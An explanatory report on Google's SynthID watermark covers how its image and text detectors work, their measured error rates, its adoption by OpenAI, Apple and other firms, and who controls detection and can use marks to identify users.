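# Who controls detection when one company's watermark becomes an industry standard

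## What a watermark detector does and what its answer means

Companies that sell generative AI increasingly put watermarks in what their models produce, so that software can recognise it later. These watermarks are patterns too faint for people to notice but regular enough for a program to find. They can be in the pixels of an image, the frequencies of a sound clip or the word choice of a text. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a watermark called SynthID for images in August 2023 and has since extended it to video, audio and text. Other companies now use it too. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page lists OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Kakao as partners whose media Google's public checking site can read, with Apple to follow.

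A watermarking system consists of two programs, an encoder and a detector, and a score threshold. The encoder writes the watermark into the content. The detector, which some papers call the decoder, scores how strongly a file resembles marked content and reports a watermark if the score is above the threshold. Users normally see only the verdict ("detected" or "not detected"), not the score. A detector can read only watermarks written with its key, a secret value it shares with the encoder. If two companies use the same published method with different keys, neither company's detector will find a watermark in the other's output.

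*SYNTHID-IMAGE* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trains two neural networks, an encoder and a detector, together to watermark images. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a slightly altered copy, and the detector takes any picture and returns a score. Training teaches the detector to distinguish altered copies from originals, while limiting the visible difference between them. The training software also crops, compresses or recolours pictures at random, so the networks learn a mark that survives ordinary handling. Because the encoder only receives the finished image, the method works regardless of which model made it. Google chose this design largely because it wanted one mark that would work across all its present and future models. The design also lets a competitor add the encoder to its own image generator. In a system like this, the trained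 detector effectively serves as the key, although a deployment can add private keys for any message the mark carries.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so SynthID-Text acts while the model is still writing. A language model works in tokens (words or fragments of words). At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, replace part of that chance with a calculation. Their software combines the key with the previous four tokens to get a seed, and the seed gives every possible next token a row of pseudorandom values, each 0 or 1, which they call g-values. The software then draws a number of candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them. Candidates meet in pairs, the one with the higher first g-value goes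 through, the second g-value decides the next round, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner becomes the next token. Every candidate came from the model's own distribution, so the winner is always a token that the model could have produced anyway, and with two contestants per match the probabilities, averaged over all seeds, come out exactly as they were. To check a text later, the detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It recomputes the seed at each position, looks up the g-values of the token that actually stands there, and takes the average:

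$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $m$ the number of tournament rounds (30 in most of the experiments), $x_t$ the token at position $t$ and $r_t$ the seed at that position. In ordinary text the g-values behave like coin flips, so their average is near one half. In marked text the average is somewhat higher, because tokens that win the tournament tend to have high g-values. A detector with the wrong key computes the wrong seeds, so it gets an average near one half even for marked text and does not detect the watermark.

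### How often detectors err

A detector's false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it reports as marked. Its true positive rate is the share of marked content that it reports as marked. Lowering the detection threshold raises both rates, so a true positive rate means little unless the testers also give the false positive rate at which they measured it.

Gowal and colleagues applied 30 everyday edits, such as crops, rotations, filters and compression, to 10,000 photographic images, using the harshest settings they considered reasonable. They set the threshold so that about one unmarked image in a thousand would trigger the detector. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, still caught 99.72 percent of the marked images, while the best rival caught 83.37 percent. This is a strong result for everyday edits, but the test did not include deliberate attacks, and Google's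 own researchers ran it. The result is also for the partner version, and Google gave no accuracy rates for its public checking site in the documents reviewed in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

Watermarks are much harder to detect in text than in images. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the open-source SynthID-Text code on two freely downloadable models and allowed a false positive rate of 1 percent, ten times the rate in Google's image test. The detector caught 39 percent of marked passages at 200 tokens and between 56 and 59 percent at 400. Longer passages are easier to detect because every extra token adds evidence to the average. Predictable text is harder because the tournament has nothing to choose between when only one next word will do. The detector did barely better than chance on computer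 code, which is short and exact. Between 25 and 31 percent of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

These figures come from the plain averaging score, and Google's released code also includes a trained detector, which may do better. Nemecek and colleagues had no public tool with which to test the systems that Google and Anthropic actually run. (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has marked Claude's text with a version of the same method since August 2026.)

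A watermark detector can leave borderline cases undecided. Google's released text detector has two thresholds and returns "uncertain" for scores that fall between them.

### Marks that carry a message

Some watermarks can only be detected as present or absent. In the published SynthID-Text scheme, for example, the detector checks whether a text scores high under the key. Other watermarks carry a payload, extra bits that can record information such as which company's model made the content. SynthID-O fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and Gowal and colleagues treat the payload as the way to tell apart customers who use the same watermark.

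SynthID-O's detector has one output that scores whether an image carries a watermark and another output for each bit of the message. Under the harshest combinations of edits, it still recognised 98 percent of marked images but read individual message bits correctly only 89 percent of the time, before any error correction. The detector can therefore recognise that a heavily edited image is watermarked but misread the message identifying who made it.

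Even a watermark without a payload can reveal which customer a text came from. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a separate key, then identify the source of a text by trying keys until one matched. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), neither Claude's watermark nor its key contains anything that could be traced back to a user or an organisation. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute this by experiment.

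### Watermark detectors, metadata checkers and classifiers

Much of the public argument about "AI watermarking" concerns tools that are not watermarks. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 legislative and policy documents from the United States and the European Union and finds that they sometimes use the term for invisible marks alone and sometimes for every method of tracing where content came from.

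One such method is signed metadata. Under C2PA, an open standard named after the industry coalition that maintains it, a company can attach Content Credentials to a file. These are a cryptographically signed note stating where the file came from and how people or software edited it. Any compatible program can verify the signature because doing so requires no secret, though which signers the program should trust is a separate question. Content Credentials can also hold far more detail than a watermark, but the note is separate from the image itself and can be lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing, format changes and ordinary uploads among the ways this happens, and gives this as the reason for adding SynthID to OpenAI's images as well.

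A classifier is a program, such as the commercial product Pangram, that guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text, usually after training on examples of human and machine writing. It needs no watermark, key or cooperation from the model's maker, so it can flag text from companies that mark nothing. But its accuracy depends on how far machine prose differs from human prose in general. Dathathri and colleagues expect that difference to shrink as models improve, and they note that classifiers may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in 2023, citing low accuracy. This record does not carry over directly to watermark detectors, which wrongly flag unmarked text when its words happen to match the key, whatever its style.

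Products that run several checks at once make the three harder to tell apart. When someone uploads a photo to Google's Gemini app and asks whether AI made it, the app looks for both a SynthID watermark and Content Credentials and answers in conversational prose. OpenAI's verification site also checks for both.

### Reading a verdict

"Detected" is the stronger of the two answers, and it means that a model using this mark probably generated or edited at least part of the content. For images and video, Google says it means that its AI made or edited all or part of the file. Anthropic warns that its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A Claude translation of an essay written entirely by a human also carries the mark, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Google acknowledges that in very rare cases its detector can report a watermark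 in content that has none.

A worse mistake is to read "not detected" as "a human made this". Google cautions on the portal that this result does not entirely rule out AI, and most of the reasons are ordinary.

A detector may find no watermark because the maker doesn't use the mark, or because the person checking used the wrong detector. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) explains that the Gemini app finds only SynthID marks from Google's own tools and OpenAI's site finds only those from OpenAI's tools, while Google's public portal covers several companies. For example, Gemini will find no watermark in a picture made with ChatGPT in the summer of 2026, but the portal should find one in the same picture.

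The file may also be too old to have a watermark. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio at the end of July, so most of what its tools produced before those dates has no SynthID mark, and the encoder cannot add one to files already in circulation. Heavy compression and editing weaken an image mark. For text, Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) warns that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

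Sometimes the encoder had little or no room to embed a watermark. Gowal and colleagues describe leaving some content unmarked, such as nearly uniform images, where even a faint mark might show. Google tells Gemini users that the result may be unclear for a very simple picture or a very small edit. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also lists very short passages, and the output of some older Claude models when a developer has changed the settings that control randomness.

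Google tells users on its Gemini help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, that an image without a SynthID mark "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". That claim is too strong because, as Google acknowledges further down the page, a mark can escape detection after many alterations. OpenAI words its result more carefully and draws no definitive conclusion when its tool finds neither a watermark nor metadata.

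If an image is detailed and barely edited, the detector would very likely find a recent Google model's watermark in it. A negative result is therefore good evidence that no such model produced the image, but only weak evidence that no AI did.

### Why someone has to run the detector

Google has published the SynthID-Text method in full and released working code, but the code cannot detect Gemini's watermark without Gemini's key, which Google keeps secret. Anthropic built Claude's watermark on the same method with a different key, so neither company can detect the other's watermark. In the usual scheme, someone who holds the key has to run the detector for everyone else. This secrecy is a design choice, since cryptographers have designed schemes in which anyone with a public key can check for a watermark without being able to forge one.

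## How Google's SynthID spread to its competitors

Google runs the detector for a growing share of AI-generated images and audio, including files made with its competitors' tools. When Google launched SynthID in August 2023, the watermark covered only images from its own tools. Nvidia adopted it in 2025, and OpenAI, Kakao, ElevenLabs and Apple followed in 2026.

### From Google's own images to Apple's phones

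The chipmaker Nvidia was SynthID's first outside adopter, meaning a company that puts Google's watermark, or one built on its method, into its own output. Nvidia's use of it was small. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) describes a partnership that covered videos from a preview version of Cosmos, one of Nvidia's AI models.

The same post, from 20 May 2025, announced a portal where people could upload a file and check it for the mark. Google first let in a small group of testers and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. The portal could detect the mark only in content made with Google's tools. Google also announced a partnership with GetReal Security, a content verification firm, so that partners could detect the mark as well as add it. Everyone else had to wait until November 2025, when Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini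 app* introduced a check for images made by Google's AI.

The big jump came on 19 May 2026, when Google (2026) announced at its annual developer conference that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs, a company known for synthetic voices, would also adopt SynthID. The National (2026) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, argued there that the tool would become more useful if other AI companies used it. Pichai also spoke openly of Google's ambition of "setting the standard for transparency for the AI era".

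The same day, OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its programming interface. It had already used visible watermarks in its Sora video tool and an audio watermark in its speech generator, Voice Engine. Adobe, Microsoft and Meta had each released an image watermark that anyone could download, and Gowal and colleagues used all three as baselines in the test that Google's partner version won. OpenAI did not compare SynthID with these alternatives in its announcement, but it called the mark durable and "cross-platform", which suggests it wanted a mark that tools other than its own would look for. On 31 July it added SynthID to audio and opened a programming interface for checking files. On 5 October it announced marking for text in the European Union, which is harder to classify.

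In June, Apple (2026) announced that photos adjusted with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, would automatically carry a SynthID watermark. MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026) reported that every picture from Image Playground, Apple's image generator, would carry one too.

On 7 October 2026 Google opened the portal to the general public. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) presented it as a way to identify content from Google and its industry partners. Google DeepMind does not name ElevenLabs among the partners on its SynthID page, although Google had announced the company alongside OpenAI five months earlier. The list starts with "including", so it may be incomplete, but Google does not confirm there that the portal can read ElevenLabs' audio.

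Apple has since begun adding SynthID watermarks to AI images. *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* (Chawake, 2026) reported the change on 27 October, and the matching updates for Apple's tablets, computers and headset include it too. The released version covers slightly less than was promised in June. According to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026), Image Playground marks everything it makes, and the Photos app marks pictures when someone uses AI to extend them or shift their viewpoint. Edits with Clean Up, which erases unwanted objects, are marked only if the changes are larger. Older photos are marked only if their owner edits them again.

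Apple did not add a detector, so an iPhone can write a SynthID mark into a photo, but the Photos app cannot read it. Apple updated its support pages on 5 November, and they tell users to upload the picture to Google's portal, according to 凤凰网's *肉眼不可见：苹果iOS 27.2新增隐形水印，AI生图/修图均有迹可查* (2026).

### How much content carries the mark

Google has given a running total at each stage, though the units change from one announcement to the next.

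| Date | Google's count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | more than 10 billion | pieces of content |
| November 2025 | more than 20 billion | pieces of content |
| May 2026 | more than 100 billion | images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio |
| October 2026 | more than 180 billion | images and videos |

The first two figures come from Google's own posts, the third from InfoQ (2026), and the fourth from gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Gowal and colleagues used yet another unit in 2025, "images and video frames", so an eight-second clip at 24 frames a second counts 192 times. The table is therefore a better guide to the direction of growth than to its exact speed.

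Before 19 May 2026, Nvidia was the only outside adopter of SynthID that Google had announced, and its partnership began with a preview of one product. Nearly all of the first 100 billion watermarks, which were made before OpenAI joined, must therefore have come from Google's own tools.

Google has not said how many of the next 80 billion came from its partners. They accumulated in under five months, at roughly 570 million a day, compared with about 440 million a day over the preceding six months. OpenAI's images could account for some of the increase, but so could growth in Google's own services. The share of AI-generated images that carry a mark can't be calculated from these totals, because nobody has a count of the unmarked ones.

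### What an adopter gets

What a company gets when it adopts SynthID depends on what Google shares. Gowal and colleagues describe three settings for deploying the image watermark: an internal service, a service for other companies, and open models. Google can put the encoder and the detector in different settings. It can also train several versions of SynthID and treat each one differently.

When Google runs SynthID as an internal service, it watermarks only the output of its own models. It can keep the detector private, or let trusted partners or the public submit files and receive only the result. SynthID's image watermark worked this way until the Nvidia partnership. This arrangement is also the safest for Google because outsiders never have the same image with and without the watermark. An attacker with many such pairs can compare them to work out what the encoder changes, then remove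 or forge the watermark.

When Google offers SynthID as a service, another company can use both the encoder, which adds the watermark, and the detector, which checks for it. The adopter gets a watermark that Google has already trained and tested, and it can decide whether to let its own users check files. Google takes on more risk, since its customers now see marked and unmarked versions of the same image and may also hold some of the secrets. As one precaution, Gowal and colleagues mention giving trusted customers only the encoder. OpenAI seems to have both programs, because it offers a public site for checking its own marks. Apple looks more like an encoder-only customer, but that is a guess from what users can see, and Apple may well have a detector for internal use.

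With open models, anyone can download the encoder, the detector or both. This gives an adopter the most independence, because it no longer needs Google's permission or servers. But an attacker with the detector can keep adjusting a picture until the mark disappears, so Gowal and colleagues expect removal to become easy and forgery to become the bigger worry. They would counter forgery by deriving payloads from private keys. They also warn that an open version could help people attack the closed ones, because a method that defeats one neural network often defeats a similar one. Google has released its text watermarking code openly, but it offers its external image model only through partnerships.

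An adopter can remain dependent on Google after the partnership ends. Once a marked file is in circulation, its mark stays in the form the encoder gave it, so a detector has to keep recognising old versions for as long as anyone wants to check old files. Google can update the detector at any time, which can change the results for an adopter's files without any action by the adopter. If OpenAI switched to another watermark tomorrow, the images it has made since May 2026 would still carry SynthID, and OpenAI could keep checking them only if it had access to a detector that reads SynthID.

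### How one detector tells customers apart

If several companies use the same watermark, finding the mark shows only that one of them probably made the file, and the payload has to identify which one. One detector looks for the mark, and a second step reads the payload, which Google can skip when it only wants to know whether a mark is there. If Google had instead trained a separate watermark for each model or customer, it would have to run many detectors on every file.

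The reading step has to cope with the errors that heavy editing causes. Suppose Google gave each customer an eight-bit number, which is enough for 256 customers. At the 89 percent accuracy per bit that Google measured under its harshest edits, the detector would get all eight bits right only about 39 percent of the time:

$$0.89^{8} \approx 0.39$$

The payload has 136 bits, however, so the encoder could repeat the number 17 times. The detector would then take a majority vote on each bit and get the number wrong in about one in 5,000 images, assuming bit errors are independent. This layout is invented for illustration, but Gowal and colleagues do recommend some form of redundant coding. They also suggest comparing the detector's reading with the list of payloads in use, and not naming a customer if more than one fits.

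Declining to give a result matters because misreading a payload can wrongly attribute an image to a company whose model didn't make it, while missing a mark only leaves the user no better informed. When the portal attributes an image to OpenAI, Google is making a factual claim about a competitor's product.

Simons found that Gemini and OpenAI's site each report only one company's marks, while the portal covers several. Payloads containing a number for each company would explain this, since each tool could look for the same watermark and ignore other companies' numbers. But Google could get the same result by giving each partner its own version of the encoder and having the portal run a detector for each. Uploading files cannot show which arrangement Google uses, and Google has not said.

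A payload can also hold more than a company name. Gowal and colleagues describe using it to serve different models, users and deployment scenarios, and 136 bits would be enough to number every account at every partner. OpenAI tells users on its help page that its checking tool does not identify who created a file, but the mark may contain more than the tool reports.

The second step may soon also have to identify which kind of mark the detector has found. 凤凰网 reports that Apple's new iPhone 18 Pro has a feature called Apple Reference Image, which uses the SynthID standard to mark genuine camera data at pixel level so that owners can prove a photo is real. If that is right, a SynthID mark will sometimes be evidence that a camera took the picture, and a detector that reported only "mark found" would mislead people.

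### Adopting the service or only the method

When Anthropic began marking Claude's text in August 2026, it built on the published SynthID method with its own key, so it did not need Google's detector. It promised a public interface for checking text, and Nemecek and colleagues note that Anthropic alone will govern it.

A company can adopt SynthID in two ways, which differ in who controls detection. In service adoption, the company uses an encoder that Google trained, and Google has a detector that reads the result. This makes Google the detector owner, meaning it holds the detector and its keys and decides how people may use it. In method adoption, the company takes a published recipe, chooses its own key and runs its own detector.

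For technical reasons, competitors are more likely to adopt SynthID's text watermark as a method and its image watermark as a service. Anyone can run the published text method with a new key, but in the image system the trained detector is in effect the key. A competitor could follow Gowal and colleagues' paper and train its own encoder and detector, but Google's portal could not detect the resulting watermark. An image company that wants the portal to detect its watermarks therefore has to use an encoder that Google supplies.

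Sharing keys would let one text detector cover several companies, but it is risky because the same key both detects and writes a text watermark. If Anthropic gave Google the key to Claude's watermark, Google could also produce text that Anthropic's detector would attribute to Claude. Google could likewise produce images that would be attributed to other companies, since it trained the encoder they use. The companies that adopted the service have evidently accepted this risk.

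It is less clear which watermark OpenAI uses for text in the EU. Its notice of 5 October cites the EU AI Act as the reason for marking text but doesn't name the watermark. OpenAI had already built its own text watermark, and in 2024 it explained why it had not released it. It could be using that one, or it could be running SynthID-Text with its own key, as Anthropic did. The notice describes the text marking as an expansion of the work that brought SynthID to images and audio, which is at most a weak hint that OpenAI chose SynthID-Text. OpenAI's help page lists SynthID as the signal for images and audio but lists no signal for text.

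A service deal with Google looks less likely because Google's public portal accepts only images, video and audio, although the version it announced for testers in 2025 was meant to accept text too. A private arrangement remains possible. If OpenAI uses its own watermark or key for text, it controls detection of that text, even though Google's portal can check its images and audio.

Each kind of adoption has a drawback for the public. With images, a journalist can check a suspicious picture for marks from at least five companies on one site, but has to accept Google's result. With text, control is spread more evenly among companies, but checking works less well. Even if every company opened its detector to the public, a teacher would have to run a suspicious essay through them one by one, and if the text was too short or too heavily rewritten for one detector, the others would probably miss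 it too.

Companies that adopt SynthID as a service give up different amounts of control over detection. OpenAI runs a checking site and an interface for developers, but Google's portal can also check OpenAI's output. OpenAI's site does not check Google's. In May OpenAI said it aimed to support cross-platform checks in the following months, and Google's portal has since provided one. Apple depends on Google more heavily because it offers customers no detector and sends them to Google's website to find out what Apple's software did to their photos.

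### What the contracts leave unknown

The companies announced these partnerships without publishing the terms. The most important unknown is who runs the detector behind OpenAI's checking site. OpenAI calls the site its own tool, but the site could use a copy of Google's detector on OpenAI's servers or send each file to a detector that Google hosts. With its own copy, OpenAI could keep checking its files if Google withdrew. If Google hosts the detector, it could shut off the service and might also see every file that people submit.

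The same question applies to encoding. If Google hosts an encoder for its partners, their customers' pictures must pass through Google's servers before anyone sees them. This seems unlikely for Apple, which runs the new Image Playground model on Private Cloud Compute, its own privacy-focused server system. Apple would presumably want to add the watermark there too, but its announcements don't describe that step.

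The companies also haven't said who pays whom, who assigns the payloads, whether a partner can correct a verdict about its own output, or whether a partner that leaves keeps the right to detect its old files. Google has a commercial reason to offer generous terms while it is recruiting partners, and it would have less reason once leaving had become expensive. Without the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the partners protected themselves against less generous terms later.

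The table shows who runs each detector as of early December 2026, as far as the companies have made it public.

| Company | Content type | Mark | Who runs the detector | Whose output that detector reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video, audio | SynthID | Google, through its portal | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao, Apple |
| Google | Images, video, audio | SynthID | Google, through the Gemini app | Google only |
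| Google | Gemini's text | SynthID-Text with Google's key | Google, but not through the public portal | Google only |
| OpenAI | Images, audio | SynthID, with Content Credentials on images | Google, through its portal | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao, Apple |
| OpenAI | Images, audio | SynthID, with Content Credentials on images | OpenAI, through its site and developer interface | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI | Text in the EU | Not named in the October notice | Not named in the October notice | Unknown |
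| Nvidia | Video from Cosmos | SynthID | Google, through its portal | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao, Apple |
| Kakao | Not specified by Google | SynthID | Google, through its portal | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao, Apple |
| ElevenLabs | Not specified by Google | SynthID, announced in May 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Apple | Generated images and AI-edited photos | SynthID and Content Credentials | Google, through its portal | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao, Apple |
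| Anthropic | Claude's text | A version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's key | Anthropic | Anthropic only |

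## Who may query the detector and what the owner alone can see

Since October 2026, almost anyone has been able to ask Google whether a file carries a SynthID mark. But Google limits how often they can ask, and its answer leaves out most of what the detector computes.

### From upload to verdict

Visitors to Google's portal have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. A Google representative confirmed to Simons that there are no other login options and no way to check a file without logging in.

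The portal accepts 11 image formats, three video formats and six audio formats. Google recommends uploading the best copy available. For an image, the portal reports only whether it found a mark, while for video and audio it also flags the segments that carry one. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) describes Google's sample result, which reads that the media "was made or edited with Google AI" and includes a warning that the file may have changed since.

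Google deletes the upload after returning the result, but Rijo reports that it keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours, a fingerprint that would normally let Google recognise the same file again without keeping a copy. Google may use it to spot an attacker who uploads hundreds of slightly altered copies of one picture to find out when the mark disappears, but that is a guess. Google also sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software.

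Google limits each Gemini app user to about ten image checks, ten video checks and ten audio checks in any 24 hours, one file at a time. Videos must be shorter than 90 seconds, and no file may exceed 100 megabytes. These limits are enough for someone checking a photo from a family chat but far too low for testing the detector. To be 95 percent confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one unmarked image in a thousand, a researcher would have to check about 3,000 unmarked images without a false alarm, which would take one account 300 days.

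### Who gets more than the public

Other companies also run hosted detectors, which outsiders can query but not inspect. The EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, compared several of them in summer 2026, shortly before Google opened its portal to everyone. The table combines the EBU's findings with the companies' own terms.

| Who | Tool | Whose marks it reports | Conditions |
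|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Google's portal | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao (Apple to follow) | Daily limits, no bulk checking by software |
| Signed-in Gemini users | Gemini app | Google | About ten checks of each media type in 24 hours |
| The public | OpenAI's site | OpenAI | Images and audio, no video |
| Developers and organisations | OpenAI's programming interface | OpenAI | Automated checks allowed |
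| The public | Meta's checker | Meta | Videos up to 50 megabytes |
| The public | TikTok's checker (preview) | TikTok and other ByteDance tools | Images up to 20 megabytes, videos up to 100 |
| The public | Anthropic's promised interface for text | Anthropic | Anthropic will set them |
| Selected cloud customers | Google's AI Content Detection API | Unclear | Application required, images only |

OpenAI invites developers and organisations to build its checks into their own workflows through a programming interface, so a news agency can automatically screen every incoming picture for OpenAI's mark. The terms of Google's portal forbid the agency to use software to screen the same pictures for Google's mark. OpenAI's tool does not accept video, and the EBU found journalists uploading screenshots from suspicious clips instead.

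Journalists had access to Google's portal more than a year before the public did, but they had to qualify. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* required applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to apply from a work email address linked to a Google account. Google warned that for legal reasons it might not be able to support institutions in some countries. It told freelancers to enter "freelance/independent" as their publisher, although many have no newsroom email address. An academic who studied watermarks but did no verification work would not have met the conditions, even though Google had invited researchers to join the waiting list when it announced the portal.

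Google has a separate detection service for businesses. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) lists Shutterstock, Snap, Fox Sport and Canva among the companies testing it. It isn't clear whether the service reads SynthID. According to Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images*, it looks for pixel-level artifacts, noise patterns and spectral anomalies in images from Google's and other companies' models, as a classifier would. The documentation does not mention a watermark. Google does not keep the images. It forbids customers to use the output as the sole basis for a takedown or for punishing a user, and it accepts no liability if they rely on it.

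A platform that handles millions of uploads a day therefore has no published way to check them all for SynthID. At Gemini's limits, screening a million images a day would take 100,000 accounts. The platform could negotiate privately with Google or look for Content Credentials, which many files lack. Meta, one of the largest image hosts, uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and is not on Google's list of SynthID partners.

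Adopters have at most a partial advantage in detection. Unless OpenAI's unpublished contract gives it more access, an OpenAI employee who wants to know whether Gemini made a picture has to use Google's portal like everyone else.

### What stays with the owner

On the portal, only Google sees the score behind a verdict. Other users see "detected" whether a picture barely passes the threshold or passes it easily, and "not detected" whether it falls just short or was never watermarked. Google also holds the calibration data, the files on which it measured how often the detector errs, and query limits make it very slow for anyone else to assemble a substitute.

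Google can also read the watermark's payload, while users learn at most which company's tools made or edited the file. Google keeps the keys private mainly for security, since anyone with a text key could forge the mark.

Because users must sign in, Google can connect each check to an account, and it has to count each account's checks to enforce a daily limit. A reporter who uploads an unpublished photo to the portal reveals to Google that the photo exists and that somebody doubts it. Even a fingerprint that lasts 24 hours is enough for Google to notice thousands of people checking the same picture during a breaking story. When the picture came from ChatGPT, Google learns which of a competitor's images the public finds suspicious. Only Google is in a position to use the information in these ways, though none of this shows that it does.

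Google's largest privilege is the scale at which it can run the detector. It can check the images in its search index or the videos on YouTube without anyone's permission, and its own daily limits don't apply to it. Constantin reports more than a million verification requests a day across Search, the Gemini app and Chrome. SynthID was marking roughly 570 million images and videos a day over the summer of 2026, so the public makes about one request for every 570 newly marked files.

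### When a mark identifies an account

A detector owner could learn which user made a file. In *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) argue that researchers have focused on people who remove or forge watermarks and neglected those who repeatedly read them to track someone's activity.

Their scenario is one that Nemecek and colleagues also point out: a company gives each account its own key and so needs no payload. To find out who produced a text $x$, the company runs the detector once for every account's key and picks the account with the highest score:

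$$\hat{e}(x) = \arg\max_{e} D_{k_e}(x)$$

Here $k_e$ is the key of account $e$ and $D_{k_e}(x)$ is the detector's score for the text under that key. The company accepts the match only if the score also passes that key's threshold, and otherwise names nobody.

Aremu and colleagues tested nine text watermarks and three image watermarks with up to 16 simulated accounts. Every account used the same prompts, so the subject matter could not reveal which account produced an output. They set each key's threshold to wrongly flag 1 percent of the outputs made under other keys. With all 16 accounts, every method named the right account for at least 96 percent of outputs.

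The nine text methods included SynthID-Text, but 96 percent looks optimistic for deployed systems because attributing a text requires detecting its mark first. Nemecek and colleagues detected at most 59 percent of SynthID-Text passages.

Sixteen accounts is also a small number. Aremu and colleagues caution that their 1 percent error rate applies to each key separately. If the errors are independent, a text that came from none of the 16 accounts still has a fair chance of matching one of them:

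$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

With a thousand keys at the same threshold, a false match is almost certain. A company with millions of users could require much higher scores, but would then need longer texts. Images are easier because SynthID's payload has room for an account number, so there is no need to search through keys. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, likewise consider personalised marks realistic for images and video but much less so for text, which has too little room for a strong one. The two papers are compatible, since telling 16 accounts apart takes only four bits.

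Aremu and colleagues then tested whether an outsider with no key or detector could tell which account produced an output. The outsider collects outputs whose source is known, such as posts under a company's name, and trains a classifier to recognise each account's mark. For text they used KGW, an older watermark that nudges a model towards a pseudorandom half of its vocabulary at each step. In their settings, the key and the previous token determine which half, so each key leaves a stable pattern of favoured word pairs that a classifier can learn. With 100 labelled outputs per account, the classifier picked the right account out of 16 in 11.3 percent of cases, against 6.25 percent for guessing. With 4,000 it reached 73.0 percent. For images they used Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the generator's starting noise, and the classifier reached 91.0 percent.

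The controls make this convincing. When the researchers removed the watermark or gave all the accounts the same key, the classifier's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, so it had been recognising keys rather than writing styles or subjects.

In practice the threat from outsiders looks smaller, because few people publish 4,000 outputs under their own name. The simulated image accounts differed in the size and shape of the hidden pattern as well as the random seed, which probably made them easier to tell apart. SynthID-Text derives its seeds from the previous four tokens, so any one pattern recurs far less often than in KGW. The researchers did not test outsiders against SynthID-Text.

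Even an accurate classifier can flag mostly other people's texts when the target wrote very few of the texts it checks. In another test, a classifier trained to spot one account's text found all 100 of that account's outputs but wrongly flagged 48 of 1,500 others, or 3.2 percent. If one text in a thousand came from the target, about 32 of every 33 flagged texts would be someone else's.

The owner doesn't face most of these obstacles, so Aremu and colleagues want governance to focus on how companies assign keys and who can use the detector. They single out three decisions. The first is how many people share a key, since the mark reveals less about each person when more people share it. The second is how long a key stays in use, although replacing keys protects nobody if the observer has a record linking the old ones to the new. The third is who may query the detector and see which key belongs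 to whom. The EU's transparency code already sets purpose and retention limits for detection services, and Aremu and colleagues would extend such limits to attribution. They did not test any of these measures experimentally.

AI companies already log every request, so they can identify a user without a watermark, but those logs stay with the company. A watermark travels with the file, and anyone who has the detector and the list of keys can use it to identify the user. If a company lends both to the police for one investigation and doesn't take them back or change the keys, the police can go on attributing everything the accounts on the list publish, including material posted on other services.

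A detector shared among competitors creates a privacy risk that the study does not discuss. If OpenAI put account numbers into the SynthID payload, Google could read the numbers but not the customers' names, because only OpenAI would have the list matching the two. Google could still see that the same OpenAI customer had made two particular pictures. If that customer posted one of them under a real name, Google could tell who had made all the others.

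### What the vendors promise

No company has announced that it uses its watermark to tell users apart. Anthropic denies doing so with either Claude's watermark or its key. OpenAI's narrower statement covers only what the checking tool reports, and Google's researchers have described using the payload for this purpose.

Outsiders can check very little of this. A hosted detector would return "detected" for two people's texts whether or not the texts were marked with the same key. The best available experiment would borrow the design of the monitoring study. A tester would open several accounts, give each one the same prompts thousands of times, and train a classifier to tell the accounts apart. If the classifier succeeded, that would be strong evidence of account-specific marks. Failure would be only weak evidence against them, because a well-designed mark can carry an account number without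 leaving a pattern that a classifier could learn.

An auditor could determine much faster whether the watermark can identify users by reading the code that calls the encoder. If the encoder receives no account number and every user has the same key, the watermark cannot identify anyone. Aremu and colleagues ask companies to disclose how many people share each key, how long keys last and who can query the detector. Anthropic's statement covers only some of this information.

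### Why a sample may be harder to get than a detector

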